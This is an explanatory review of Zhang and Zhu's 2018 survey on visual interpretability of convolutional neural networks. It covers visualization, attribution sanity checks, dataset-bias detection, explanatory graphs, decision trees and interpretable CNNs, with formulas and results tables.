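# Zhang and Zhu's 2018 survey "Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning"

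## What the survey is and how it divides the field

*Visual interpretability for deep learning* (2018), by Quanshi Zhang and Song-Chun Zhu, is a 13-page review of methods for finding out what convolutional neural networks (CNNs) have learned. CNNs were the main programs used to name and locate objects in photographs during the 2010s. A CNN may name the bird in a picture correctly nearly every time, even though the people who trained it have little idea which features of the picture produced the answer. Zhang and Zhu sort research on this problem into five directions. Much of the later material in the review is their own work.

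### How a CNN works, and why its middle layers are opaque

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. A CNN passes this grid through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer has many filters, which are small grids of weights. The program lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each number in the patch by the weight above it, and records the sum of the products. It then slides the filter along a step and repeats this until it has covered the whole image. Negative sums usually become zero. A large sum means the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. The resulting grid of sums is the filter's feature map, and each cell in it is a unit.

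Filters in the first layer take pixels as input, so they can detect little more than an edge or a patch of colour. Filters in the next layer take the first layer's feature maps as input and can combine edges into corners and textures. In higher layers, the maps shrink and each unit has a larger receptive field, which is the part of the photograph it depends on.

Suppose that a filter near the top responds to birds' heads and that its feature map is only 3 by 3. For a photograph with the bird's head in the upper right, the map might be

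$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.1 & 0.9 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 0.9 means that something in the upper right looks a lot like a head. The small numbers beside it come from the overlap between neighbouring receptive fields. If the photograph were mirrored, the 0.9 would move to the upper left. The last layers of the network combine all the maps into one score per label ("bird", "cat" and so on). Real networks are much bigger. A layer may have hundreds of filters, and each map may have hundreds of units.

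Training starts from random weights. A program runs labelled photographs through the network, compares each output with the label, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Researchers call this end-to-end learning. The error depends on the final output alone, so nothing in the procedure rewards a filter for responding only to heads. Suppose the filter also responds to tails, an example from Zhang and Zhu. It might then output 0.9 in one corner of a photograph and 0.8 in the opposite corner. The later layers can use both values, since heads and tails are both good evidence of a bird, so the training error is no worse. But a person looking at the 0.8 can't tell whether the filter has found a head or a tail. Zhang and Zhu call this a mixture of patterns, and they use "disentangling" to mean separating the patterns so that each can have its own meaning.

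Clean bird filters do exist in a network trained specially to produce them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained such a network to recognise birds in a follow-up paper, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*. They labelled its filters by hand and found that 19.2% responded to the head, 21.2% to the neck and 36.5% to the torso. The rest responded to wings, feet, hips and tails.

### Who wrote it, and when

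Zhang and Zhu submitted the article to *Frontiers of Information Technology & Electronic Engineering*, a journal of Zhejiang University and Springer, on 2 December 2017. The journal accepted the revised text on 25 January 2018 and published it in that month's issue (volume 19, number 1, pages 27 to 39). They posted a free version on the preprint server arXiv in February. Three US agencies funded the work: the Office of Naval Research (ONR), the National Science Foundation (NSF), and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, through its explainable AI programme. The ONR grant is presumably the one for visual commonsense reasoning, a programme that Zhu led from 2016 to 2021, according to Peking University's *Song-Chun Zhu*.

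Zhang studied machine intelligence at Peking University, took a doctorate at the University of Tokyo in 2014, and that year became a postdoctoral researcher under Zhu at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), according to Zhang's biographical page, *Quanshi Zhang*. Both authors give UCLA as their only address in the survey, which came before the interpretability laboratory Zhang now runs at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The speaker's biography in VALSE's *20190116-03 可解释性AI专题* (2019), the announcement of an online seminar on interpretable AI, places Zhang at UCLA from 2014 to 2018 and in Shanghai after that.

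Zhu, the senior partner, had been at UCLA since 2002 and had spent years on a different approach to computer vision. Zhu and Mumford's *A Stochastic Grammar of Images* (2006) proposed describing pictures roughly as a linguist describes sentences, with rules for how parts combine into wholes, written as an And-Or graph. An And-node breaks a thing into components that occur together (a bird has a head, a torso and a tail), and an Or-node lists alternatives (the head faces left, or right, or towards the camera). To interpret a photograph of a bird, the program picks one branch at every Or-node, which leaves a labelled diagram of that particular bird. Zhu and Mumford learned such models from fairly small training sets and then generated new configurations from them, to cover birds that the training photographs had not included. They criticized most "discriminative" methods, a class that includes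 ordinary CNN classifiers, for being unable to generalize like that.

Zhang and Zhu treat the object part as the natural unit of meaning, prefer explanations in the form of graphs, and care more than most interpretability researchers about learning from a few examples. These preferences explain much in the survey that looks arbitrary to a reader coming from CNN research.

### The five directions

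Zhang and Zhu begin with visualization because they consider it the most direct way to examine a network. The researcher picks a unit and computes an image that shows what it responds to, or turns a whole feature map back into an image. Each image covers only one unit or map, and the viewer has to guess what the image means.

Diagnosis goes beyond visualization to look for the reasons behind a network's outputs and for its flaws, though many of its methods build on visualization techniques. Some, now usually called attribution methods, mark the regions of an image that contributed most to the answer. Others search for tiny changes to the image that change the answer, or for cases where the network relies on the wrong feature. Diagnosis does not list everything the network has stored.

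Disentanglement separates the patterns mixed together in each filter of a trained CNN and arranges them in a graph. A filter that responds to both heads and tails, for example, would get a node for each. Zhang and Zhu want the graph to show how many patterns each filter holds, which patterns become active together when a given part is present, and how those patterns are positioned relative to one another. They say this gives "a more thorough explanation" than visualization or diagnosis can.

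These methods all explain a network that has already been trained. To build an explainable model, researchers instead change the training or the architecture so that the middle layers have a readable meaning from the start. Zhang and Zhu consider this harder than explaining a trained network and note that only a few studies had tried it.

Middle-to-end learning, the last of the five, uses explanations of a model to train it. A person who can see which inner patterns represent a bird's head can teach the model through those patterns, for instance by marking the head in three photographs and removing the patterns that don't belong. The name contrasts with end-to-end learning, where people can guide the model only through labels on its final output.

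The table shows how many works Zhang and Zhu cite in their section on each direction. A work they cite in two sections counts in both.

| Direction | What the researcher does | Works cited | By Zhang, Zhu or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visualization | Makes an image of what a unit or feature map encodes | 8 | 0 |
| Diagnosis | Looks for the causes of outputs, and for flaws | 17 | 1 |
| Disentanglement | Separates the patterns in a trained network and puts them in a graph or tree | 4 | 4 |
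| Explainable models | Trains a network whose inner parts have a meaning | 13 | 4 |
| Middle-to-end learning | Teaches a model through its inner patterns | 3 | 3 |

The five directions are ordered by rising ambition: each should either explain more than the one before or make something new possible. This order organizes the article well enough, but it only loosely reflects how the directions depend on each other. One of the two disentanglement methods, a decision tree that explains single predictions, relies on filters that each represent one object part, and those filters come from a training method in the explainable-models section. Researchers can also train an interpretable network without first disentangling a finished one. The last link is the firmest, because middle-to-end learning does need inner patterns that a person can read, wherever they come from. A short section outside the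 five directions covers how to measure interpretability.

### What the authors hoped to gain

Zhang and Zhu give practical reasons for wanting all this, and the support for them varies a lot.

Zhang and Zhu argue that high test accuracy isn't enough reason to trust a CNN, because the test set usually shares the biases of the training set. Their example is a network that detects lipstick partly from the eyes. If people who wear lipstick in the photographs tend to have a certain look around the eyes, the network can score well while relying partly on the wrong feature. An explanation might reveal this problem even though test accuracy can't. This is a good reason to inspect networks, but it doesn't establish that people who see an explanation end up trusting the right ones.

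Once someone has found a bad feature, the next step would be debugging. Zhang and Zhu mention "semantically debugging network representations" in the English abstract and, more definitely, describe precise, targeted repair of flaws in the middle layers in the Chinese one. The methods in the article mostly find flaws rather than repair them. When a person does correct something by hand, they delete patterns from a graph that the researchers have extracted from the network.

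Learning from few labels is the best-supported benefit. Zhang and Zhu have measured results on locating object parts after a person has marked only a few examples, though all of these results come from their own papers. They present merging several CNNs into one "universal network", joined at the level of meanings, as future work, and offer no method or experiment for it. A year later, in the abstract for the VALSE seminar, Zhang still listed a modular universal network among the core challenges.

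### Whose work it covers, and what it leaves out

Ten of the 47 references are by one or both authors: seven joint papers, and three older ones by Zhu without Zhang. About a fifth is high for a review, but not extremely so. For disentanglement and middle-to-end learning, Zhang and Zhu cite only their own work, and they introduce the main papers on the latter as "two typical studies". They give about half a page to visualization, by then a busy field, and more than two pages and six figures to disentanglement. Of the 16 figures, 15 come from their own papers, and the other comes from a paper led by Tianfu Wu, who co-authored all three of the older Zhu papers. Some of the work was also very new, with two of the seven joint papers still in press and two others in preprint.

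It is partly true that the survey had little else to cite, because hardly anyone else was doing this kind of research in 2017. But Marcel Simon and Erik Rodner had published a method for discovering part models inside CNNs, without part labels, in 2015. Zhang and Zhu cite it in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* but not in the survey. A newcomer who relied on the survey alone would overestimate how much of the search for object parts inside CNNs came from one group. The article is a conventional, if brisk, survey up to the end of the diagnosis section. After that, it is closer to a research group's account of its own programme, with some related work by others.

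Other gaps come from the survey's focus on images. It covers language only through systems that answer questions about pictures and one method that applies grammatical rules to a text classifier. It does not cover language models. That was an ordinary choice in January 2018, five months before OpenAI's first GPT model, but it limits what a present-day reader can learn from the survey.

The lack of user studies is harder to excuse. People in the survey draw boxes around parts, answer the program's questions and delete bad patterns, but nobody asks them whether an explanation helped. DARPA, which was paying for some of this research, did want this tested. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes evaluations in which the programme's teams test whether explanations improve users' understanding, trust and task performance.

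Zhang and Zhu do not formally define interpretability. They admit that it is difficult to define and hope that good measurements will help settle what the word means. In practice, they treat a filter or graph node as interpretable if it consistently responds to the same object part across images. This standard is clear and testable, but it suits birds and faces much better than textures or whole scenes.

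Others also left the term loosely defined. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) observed in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* that each approach tends to have its own definition of explanation, stated or not. Their survey, which came out in the same month as the free version of Zhang and Zhu's article, is far wider and covers opaque decision systems of every sort. It is meant to let readers look up existing methods by type of problem, type of model and desired kind of explanation. Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, summarize its main division as four groups of methods, which explain a whole model, explain a single outcome, inspect a model's workings, or build a transparent model from the start.

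Most of Zhang and Zhu's material fits into that scheme. Visualization is inspection, attribution methods explain outcomes, an explanatory graph comes close to explaining a whole model, and interpretable CNNs are an attempt at transparent design. Middle-to-end learning fits none of the four groups because it is a way of training models, not explaining them. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) first separates explaining a finished model from designing an explainable one. In Zhang and Zhu's survey, that division falls between disentanglement and explainable models. Guidotti and colleagues treat the explanation as the end goal, while Zhang and Zhu wanted it mainly as a tool for building better vision systems with less labelled data.

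## Methods for explaining a network that is already trained

Visualization has the narrowest aim of the directions that Zhang and Zhu apply mainly to trained networks. Its goal is a picture of what a single unit or layer encodes.

### Visualization

Most visualization methods reuse the calculation that adjusts a network's weights during training, but apply it to pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, held the weights of a trained CNN fixed and adjusted the image instead. They started from an image made entirely of zeros, computed how each pixel affected the score for a chosen class, moved every pixel a little in the direction that raised the score, and repeated this. They were looking for an image $I$ that maximizes

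$$S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

Here $S_c(I)$ is the score for class $c$. The other term penalizes extreme pixel values, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

To picture a unit in a middle layer, a researcher puts its activation $f(x)$ in place of the class score. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the update as

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

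where $\eta$ is the step size. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 would raise the activation by 0.002, the gradient there is 0.2, and a step size of 0.1 brightens the pixel by 0.02. The procedure climbs to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest one. For a filter that responds to both heads and tails, the picture may therefore show only one of them, a weakness that Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*, point out.

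The survey's other main technique is the up-convolutional network, which turns a set of feature maps back into an image. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, ran photographs through AlexNet, a CNN from 2012, and recorded the activations at one layer. They then trained a second network to predict each photograph from those activations alone. Many photographs can produce nearly the same activations, so the best prediction is an average of them, which is blurred only where the layer has discarded detail. The second network recovered colours and the rough positions of large objects even from AlexNet's final class scores, although a classifier has no obvious need to keep that information.

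Zhang and Zhu warn that up-convolutional networks, unlike gradient methods, cannot mathematically guarantee that the picture reflects what the CNN encodes. A gradient comes from the CNN's own weights, but an up-convolutional network is a second network that has also learned what photographs usually look like, and it fills gaps with that knowledge. For example, when Dosovitskiy and Brox reconstructed images from some older, hand-designed features computed from greyscale pictures, the network often coloured the grass and sky correctly, although the features contained no colour.

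This comparison overstates the advantage of gradient methods. The gradient is exact, but the finished picture also depends on the penalty terms, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed penalties may introduce biases. Two of the four methods that Zhang and Zhu cite as gradient-based, the deconvolutional network and guided backpropagation, don't use the true gradient, because they change how it passes through the step that turns negative values into zero.

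Even with an exact gradient, the picture may not explain how the network handles real photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) on Inception-V1, a CNN from Google. They made pictures for the units in its last layer, where each unit stands for a known class. They then fed these pictures into the network and compared the activations in every layer with those from photographs of the same class. On their scale, two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The pictures scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. So a picture optimized for "cat" activates the cat unit mostly through a different path in the network than photographs of cats do.

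Geirhos and colleagues also proved that you can infer almost nothing about a function's values at other inputs from knowing which inputs give its highest and lowest values, unless you already know that the function is very simple. They recommend using pictures of such inputs to form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

The synthetic images carry some information. In an experiment reported in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), people looked at images that strongly excited a feature map, then guessed which of two new photographs would excite it more. They did well above chance after seeing synthetic images, but better after seeing real photographs. For most purposes, then, researchers do better to start with real photographs.

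High activation is also a poor guide to which image to trust. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies feature visualization to a model that predicts brain responses. Repeated runs for a face-selective brain area all produced face-like images, but the clearest face did not have the highest activation. The paper sensibly recommends choosing representative images by eye, though this makes it easier for researchers to find what they expect.

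### Five kinds of diagnosis

Zhang and Zhu group five kinds of work under diagnosis. The first studies a network's features as a whole, for example by measuring how well filters learned for one task serve another. The second consists of attribution methods, such as Grad-CAM and LIME. The third looks for weak points, such as tiny changes to an image that flip the prediction, or the training photographs that most influenced that prediction. The fourth refines a network after analysing its features. In one such study, Lakkaraju and colleagues divided a CNN's feature space into thousands of groups and showed people samples from each, since a group that mixes several kinds of object suggests a blind spot. The fifth looks for bias that a network has picked up from its training data, and the only example is Zhang's own work.

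Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map in the last convolutional layer, which gives one weight per filter. It then adds up the maps using those weights and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse heat map over the photograph. LIME looks for the regions the output is most sensitive to.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), published nine months after the survey, tested several of these methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down, and recomputing the heat maps at each stage. A map that explains the network should change when the network's learned weights are destroyed. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Those from guided backpropagation hardly did, and neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. A simple edge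 detector, which uses no network, produced strikingly similar images. With some other methods, the outline of a bird stayed visible even though the positive and negative values behind it no longer matched the original. Someone judging those maps by eye could therefore have missed that the learned weights were gone.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method fails depends on the images in the test. Guided backpropagation also passed when the images were built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. A saliency map should still depend on the model it is meant to explain.

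A map can depend on the network and still mark the wrong pixels. The usual test is to delete the most highly marked regions and see how far the score falls, but this test also has problems. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, the result is sensitive to the size of the deleted patches, what replaces them, and whether the tester follows the score of the predicted class or the correct one. The replacement is a problem because a black square removes information but also creates an image unlike anything the network saw in training. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proposes using feature visualization to make the replacement, by optimizing an image until the input to the network's last layer is zero.

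*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that researchers also use "faithfulness" for several measures that are not equivalent. One measure checks whether the scores for all the parts of an input add up to the change in the output, and some methods always pass it by design. A ranking of attribution methods by any one test therefore deserves little weight.

### Finding bias without test images

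Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2017) looked for a network's biases without using test images, which may share the biases of the training set. In *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*, they trained AlexNet on CelebA, which contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities labelled with 40 attributes, such as "smiling" and "black hair". They then recorded how pairs of attributes should be related. Black hair and blond hair, for instance, exclude each other. They marked 549 pairs as not related, 18 as probably positive, 21 as probably negative and 9 as definitely negative.

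The method then extracts the relations that the CNN actually uses. For each photograph, it computes the gradient of an attribute's score with respect to the feature maps of the first layer, and keeps a small set of units that matter for that attribute. This gives a list of weights $\mathbf{v}_i$ for attribute $i$. The relation between two attributes is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

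$$\varpi_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_j}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_i \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{v}_j \rVert}$$

A cosine near 1 means that the CNN uses similar evidence for both attributes. A value near 0 means that the evidence is unrelated, and a value near −1 means that evidence for one attribute is evidence against the other. If the CNN uses the eyes to recognize both smiles and black hair, the cosine will be high, even though people labeled these attributes "not related".

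A label such as "not related" has no numerical value, so the researchers had to estimate what cosine to expect for each label. They took the average and spread of the cosine over all pairs with the same label, assuming that the CNN had learned most pairs correctly. They then measured how far each pair's cosines, taken over all the training photographs, departed from the pattern for its label. This is a reasonable way to find outliers, but it would miss a fault shared by most pairs, because the fault would be part of the standard.

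To illustrate this kind of flaw, they covered the mouth in a photograph, or pasted another mouth over it, and checked the network's score for "wearing lipstick". The survey's figure gives scores of +16.93 for the original, +12.17 for the masked version and +19.77 for the pasted one. Zhang and Zhu say that the changes are not significant. The 28% fall after masking isn't trivial, but under the usual formula for turning such scores into probabilities, the network still gave lipstick a probability above 99.99% with the mouth hidden. The demonstration uses only two faces, though, so the wider experiments matter more.

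In those experiments, the CNN was wrong about lipstick 8.1% of the time and about "double chin" 4.5% of the time, against an average of 11.1% over all attributes. Yet both were among the four attributes with the largest measured bias. The method also predicted which combinations of attributes would reduce the CNN's accuracy. On the five worst combinations it found in CelebA, accuracy fell by 33.6 percentage points, from 73.8% to 40.2%. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points on combinations found by a simpler method that checked only for lopsided labels in the training data. The difference was much smaller on a set of outdoor and indoor scenes, where accuracy on the 40 worst combinations fell by 29.7 points with the first method and 27.5 with the simpler one.

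Zhang and colleagues also removed photographs to create biased training sets, and trained 70 CNNs on them. The measured bias usually shrank as they put photographs back, but not in proportion. A slight imbalance between "heavy makeup" and "pointy nose" had a huge effect, while an imbalance between "male" and "oval face" had little. This is a good argument for inspecting the network as well as the data.

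People still have to decide what counts as a bias. The researchers give the example of a CNN that uses rosy cheeks as evidence of lipstick. The two often appear together because people wear makeup, so it is debatable whether the network has made a mistake. The researchers suggest leaving such pairs out.

### The explanatory graph

In the 2019 slides *Deep Visual Models with Interpretable Features and Modularized Structures*, Zhang complains that visualization and diagnosis show only the most salient information in a network, and sets a target of explaining perhaps 70% to 90% of it. The explanatory graph was an earlier attempt at that kind of coverage.

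The method treats a feature map as a scatter of points. The higher a unit's activation, the more points it contributes at its position. The algorithm then fits a mixture model to these points, which assumes that they come from several overlapping clusters. Each cluster becomes a node in the graph and represents one part pattern, such as a horse's ear. An extra component accounts for points that fit no pattern, which are treated as noise.

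An ear can appear almost anywhere in a photograph, so a cluster cannot have a fixed position. The algorithm instead predicts where it should be from patterns in the layer above. Suppose that a head pattern usually sits at one spot and the ear 20 pixels above it. If the head turns up 50 pixels further right in a new photograph, the algorithm expects the ear 50 pixels further right too. In symbols, it expects pattern $V$ at

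$$\mu_V - \mu_{V'} + p_{V'}$$

where $\mu_V$ and $\mu_{V'}$ are the usual positions of $V$ and of the upper pattern $V'$, and $p_{V'}$ is the place where $V'$ appears in this photograph. Each node combines the predictions of 15 upper nodes, and these links are the edges of the graph. The algorithm builds the top layer first and works down, alternating between assigning points to patterns and improving the patterns. Nobody has to label any parts.

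The graph does not really show how many patterns each filter holds, although Zhang and Zhu wanted it to. In the experiments on VGG-16, a 16-layer CNN, the researchers set the number themselves, at 40 patterns per filter in the two lower layers of the graph and 20 in the two upper ones. The graph is better at showing which patterns occur together and how they are arranged.

Zhang and colleagues tested graphs on 37 animal categories from three datasets. They marked the head in three photographs of each category, then joined the matching nodes in an And-Or graph and used it to find heads in new photographs. The competing methods, which had the same three marked heads, included Fast R-CNN (a standard object detector), several older part-based models, and simple classifiers that used a CNN's features. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and true positions on a normalized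 scale, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Explanatory graph | Best of nine other methods | Earlier method by Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet animals (30 categories) | 0.125 | 0.184 | 0.134 |
| Pascal VOC animals (6 categories) | 0.177 | 0.244 | 0.177 |
| CUB birds (1 category) | 0.086 | 0.233 | 0.092 |

The survey reports that the graph cuts errors by about a third compared with the second-best method. The reduction is about that large on the ImageNet animals, just over a quarter on Pascal VOC and nearly two thirds on birds. Zhang's slides give the range as one third to two thirds. These figures exclude the group's earlier method, which used the marked heads to select patterns from the CNN. It tied with the graph on Pascal VOC and did almost as well on the other datasets. The useful new result is that the patterns can be found without labels and without losing accuracy,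 but the earlier method had already achieved most of the improvement over other people's methods. The graph also had a higher error than other methods in some categories. For cows in Pascal VOC, its error was 0.258, against 0.220 for a method by Simon, Rodner and Denzler.

Finding heads accurately shows that the nodes track real parts, but not that the CNN relies on those parts to recognize a horse, because the test doesn't connect the nodes to the network's output. The researchers call the graph a rough representation of the CNN. They also used a metric called location instability to measure how consistently each node stays on the same part.

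### A decision tree for single predictions

The decision tree does deal with the output. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, began by retraining the top of a CNN with an extra loss that pushes each filter towards one object part, so the method cannot explain just any finished network. For a given photograph, they then approximated the class score $y$ as a weighted sum over filters:

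$$y \approx \sum_d g_d x_d + b$$

Here $x_d$ is how strongly filter $d$ responds, $g_d$ is the gradient of the score with respect to that response, and $b$ is a constant. The product $g_d x_d$ is the filter's contribution. Suppose a head filter contributes 0.4, a torso filter 0.3 and a feet filter −0.1. The absolute values sum to 0.8, so the head filter's share is 50%, the torso filter's is 37.5% and the feet filter's is 12.5%. The feet filter's contribution is negative, so it lowers the score.

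This gives a separate explanation for every photograph, which is too many to read, so the tree summarizes them. The program starts with one leaf per training photograph of the category and repeatedly merges the two groups that can share an explanation with the least loss in telling the category apart from other images. The nodes near the root hold a few general explanations, perhaps one for standing birds and one for flying birds. For a new photograph, the program moves down from the root, at each step choosing the branch whose weights best match the photograph's own.

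The tree's general explanations match the CNN's classifications much more closely than the filter contributions behind them. With VGG-16, the layer just below the root had about four or five nodes. Using only those, the tree classified 91.5% to 94.4% of images correctly, depending on the dataset, compared with 95.4% to 96.7% for the CNN. Its scores were off by 5% to 8% of the CNN's range. But the overlap between the filter contributions it reported and those computed for the individual photograph was only 0.21 to 0.23, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of that gap arises because the tree drops minor filters to keep its explanations short. At the 100th layer, with several hundred nodes, the overlap was still only 0.37 to 0.67. It reaches 1 at the leaves because each leaf is the calculation for a single photograph.

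In another test, Zhang and colleagues compared the tree's estimates with the effect of switching off the filters for a given part of a bird. The average discrepancy was about 1% of the score. This figure may understate the error, because the paper's formula averages signed differences, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel out.

### Mixed patterns, polysemanticity and sparse autoencoders

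Researchers now call a unit polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Zhang and Zhu's "mixture of patterns" describes much the same difficulty, but the patterns in their mixtures are more closely related. Zhang and colleagues tuned each VGG-16 to distinguish one kind of animal from the background, so the patterns they separated were mostly parts of the same body. The explanatory graph depends on such parts, like a horse's head and neck, keeping a fairly steady distance from each other. Cats and cars have no such arrangement, so geometry would be much less help in separating them.

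A sparse autoencoder, a current tool for this problem, is a small extra network that learns to express a layer's activations as a combination of features from a long list, with only a few active at a time. It does not need geometry to do this. Each feature can draw on many filters, and those filters can contribute to other features too. But in an explanatory graph, every node belongs to a single filter, so a pattern that the CNN spreads over ten filters would have no node of its own.

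The two are otherwise alike. Both find their patterns without labels, leave a person to work out what each pattern means, and require the researcher to choose the number of patterns in advance. *SALVE* (2025), a method for controlling networks by editing such features, interprets a vision model's features by making pictures of them. It uses the same gradient procedure that Simonyan and colleagues used in 2013, with added penalties and random shifts of the image to suppress artefacts. The doubts that Geirhos and colleagues raised about such pictures therefore apply here too.

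An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the original activations, so researchers can measure how much it misses. This is a clear advantage over the explanatory graph, which discards whatever it treats as noise. But the graph records that the ear belongs above the head, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder produces a list of features with no such spatial arrangement.

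## Networks trained to be interpretable, and how interpretability was measured

Researchers can train a network to keep its patterns separate, rather than separating them after training as the explanatory graph does. Zhang and Zhu illustrate this approach with four designs and give the most space to their own, the interpretable CNN.

### The interpretable CNN

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, added an extra penalty, the filter loss, to each filter near the top of a CNN. The loss compares the filter's feature map with a set of templates, which are grids of the same size that show what the map ought to look like. For an $n$ by $n$ map there are $n^2$ templates for a part that is present, one for each position, and one more for a part that is absent. The template for a part at position $\mu$ has these values:

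$$t_{ij} = \tau \cdot \max\left(1 - \beta\,\frac{\lVert [i,j]-\mu \rVert_1}{n},\; -1\right)$$

The double bars count the horizontal and vertical steps from cell $[i,j]$ to $\mu$. The constant $\tau$ is small and positive, and $\beta$ is 4. On a 3 by 3 map, the template for a part in the upper right is

$$\tau\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -\tfrac{1}{3} & 1 \\ -1 & -1 & -\tfrac{1}{3} \\ -1 & -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

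The template for "part absent" is $-\tau$ in every cell.

The program measures the fit by multiplying each number in the map by the number in the same cell of the template and adding up the products. A map with 0.9 in the upper right, 0.1 to its left and 0.2 below it scores $0.8\tau$ on the template above and $-1.2\tau$ on the "absent" one. If the filter also responded to a tail in the lower left with 0.8, the score on the upper-right template would drop to zero. A blank map scores zero on every template, which is the highest possible score on the "absent" template.

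The program turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p(x|T) = \frac{1}{Z_T}\exp\Big(\sum_{ij} x_{ij}t_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $x$ is a feature map, $T$ is a template, and $Z_T$ makes the probabilities sum to 1 over the training images. The filter loss is the negative mutual information between the set of maps $\mathbf{X}$ and the set of templates $\mathbf{T}$:

$$\mathrm{Loss}_f = -MI(\mathbf{X};\mathbf{T}) = -\sum_{x,\,T} p(x,T)\,\log\frac{p(x,T)}{p(x)\,p(T)}$$

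Here $p(T)$ is the prior probability of template $T$, $p(x,T) = p(T)\,p(x|T)$, and $p(x) = \sum_T p(x,T)$.

Mutual information measures how much you learn about one thing by observing another. Here it is high when each map clearly matches one template rather than several. The paper's settings make all $n^2+1$ templates equally likely in advance.

Zhang and colleagues show that this loss equals a constant plus two kinds of uncertainty. The first is about whether the image belongs to the filter's category, and it falls if the filter responds to only one category. The second is about where the part is, and it falls if the map has a single peak.

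The training requires no part labels. The program assigns each filter to the category whose images activate it most. For an image of that category, it takes the filter's strongest unit as the location of the part and pushes the map towards the template centred there. For any other image, it pushes the map towards the "absent" template. The filter also receives the usual classification error, so it tends to learn a part that helps with recognition, which was usually the head.

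The method also adds a mask layer, which multiplies each map by the template centred on its peak and sets negative results to zero. Later layers therefore receive only the part of each map around its peak.

The method assumes that a filter which responds in several places has found a texture, not a part. The left and right eyes therefore need separate filters, and each image must contain only one object. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* acknowledges the one-object limit and adds that the method does not suit textures or lower layers.

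### Two measures of a filter's meaning

Zhang and Zhu describe two metrics. Filter interpretability comes from David Bau and colleagues, who had people outline objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours in test photographs. For each filter, the program keeps only the strongest 0.5% of activations and scales those areas up to the size of the photograph. It then compares the filter's area $S_f$ with the outlined area $S_k$ of a concept:

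$$IoU = \frac{|S_f \cap S_k|}{|S_f \cup S_k|}$$

This is the area the two regions share, divided by the total area they cover. If it exceeds 0.04, the filter counts as matching the concept in that photograph. The filter's score for the concept is the share of photographs containing the concept in which the filter matches it.

A threshold of 0.04 is very lenient, because two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their area. When Zhang and colleagues tested their own network, they raised the threshold to 0.2, which requires regions of equal size to share a third of their area. They measured a filter's interpretability by its best score across all the parts.

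Location instability measures how much the distance between a filter's peak and a hand-marked landmark, such as the head, varies across images. Each distance is divided by the image's diagonal, and the standard deviation is taken over many images. For example, if three photographs have 500-pixel diagonals and the peak lies 90, 100 and 110 pixels from the landmark, the scaled distances are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22, and their standard deviation is about 0.016. Distances of 50, 100 and 150 pixels would give about 0.082. The final score is the average of these standard deviations over landmarks and filters, and lower is better.

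This metric doesn't require deciding how large an area a unit "sees", and a filter can score well by detecting a part with no name, such as half a head. But the metric ignores direction, so a peak 100 pixels in front of the head counts the same as one 100 pixels behind it. Using several landmarks reduces this problem. The metric also fails for animals whose parts move freely relative to one another, and *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* gives the example of a snake's head and tail. The paper calls the evaluation of filters an open problem.

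### How well the interpretable CNN did

Zhang and colleagues modified four CNNs and tested them on the same 37 animal categories used to test the explanatory graph. The table shows averages for the six Pascal VOC animals. Each network had to tell one animal from other images. Each cell gives the ordinary network's result first, then the interpretable network's.

| Network | Filter interpretability | Location instability | Accuracy |
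|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 → 0.654 | 0.140 → 0.088 | 95.40% → 93.93% |
| VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 0.141 → 0.088 | 96.82% → 94.17% |
| VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 0.139 → 0.089 | 97.74% → 95.47% |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 0.139 → 0.096 | 98.66% → 95.39% |

Both metrics improved a lot, but the filters were still far from precise. In an image with a 500-pixel diagonal, VGG-16's instability fell from about 70 pixels to 48. Although the averages improved, VGG-S filters for sheep became slightly less interpretable.

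Accuracy fell in all twelve single-animal comparisons across the three datasets, by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points. The networks made few errors to begin with, so even a drop of a few points could be a large relative increase in errors. On the Pascal VOC animals, VGG-16's error rate more than tripled, from 1.3% to 4.6%.

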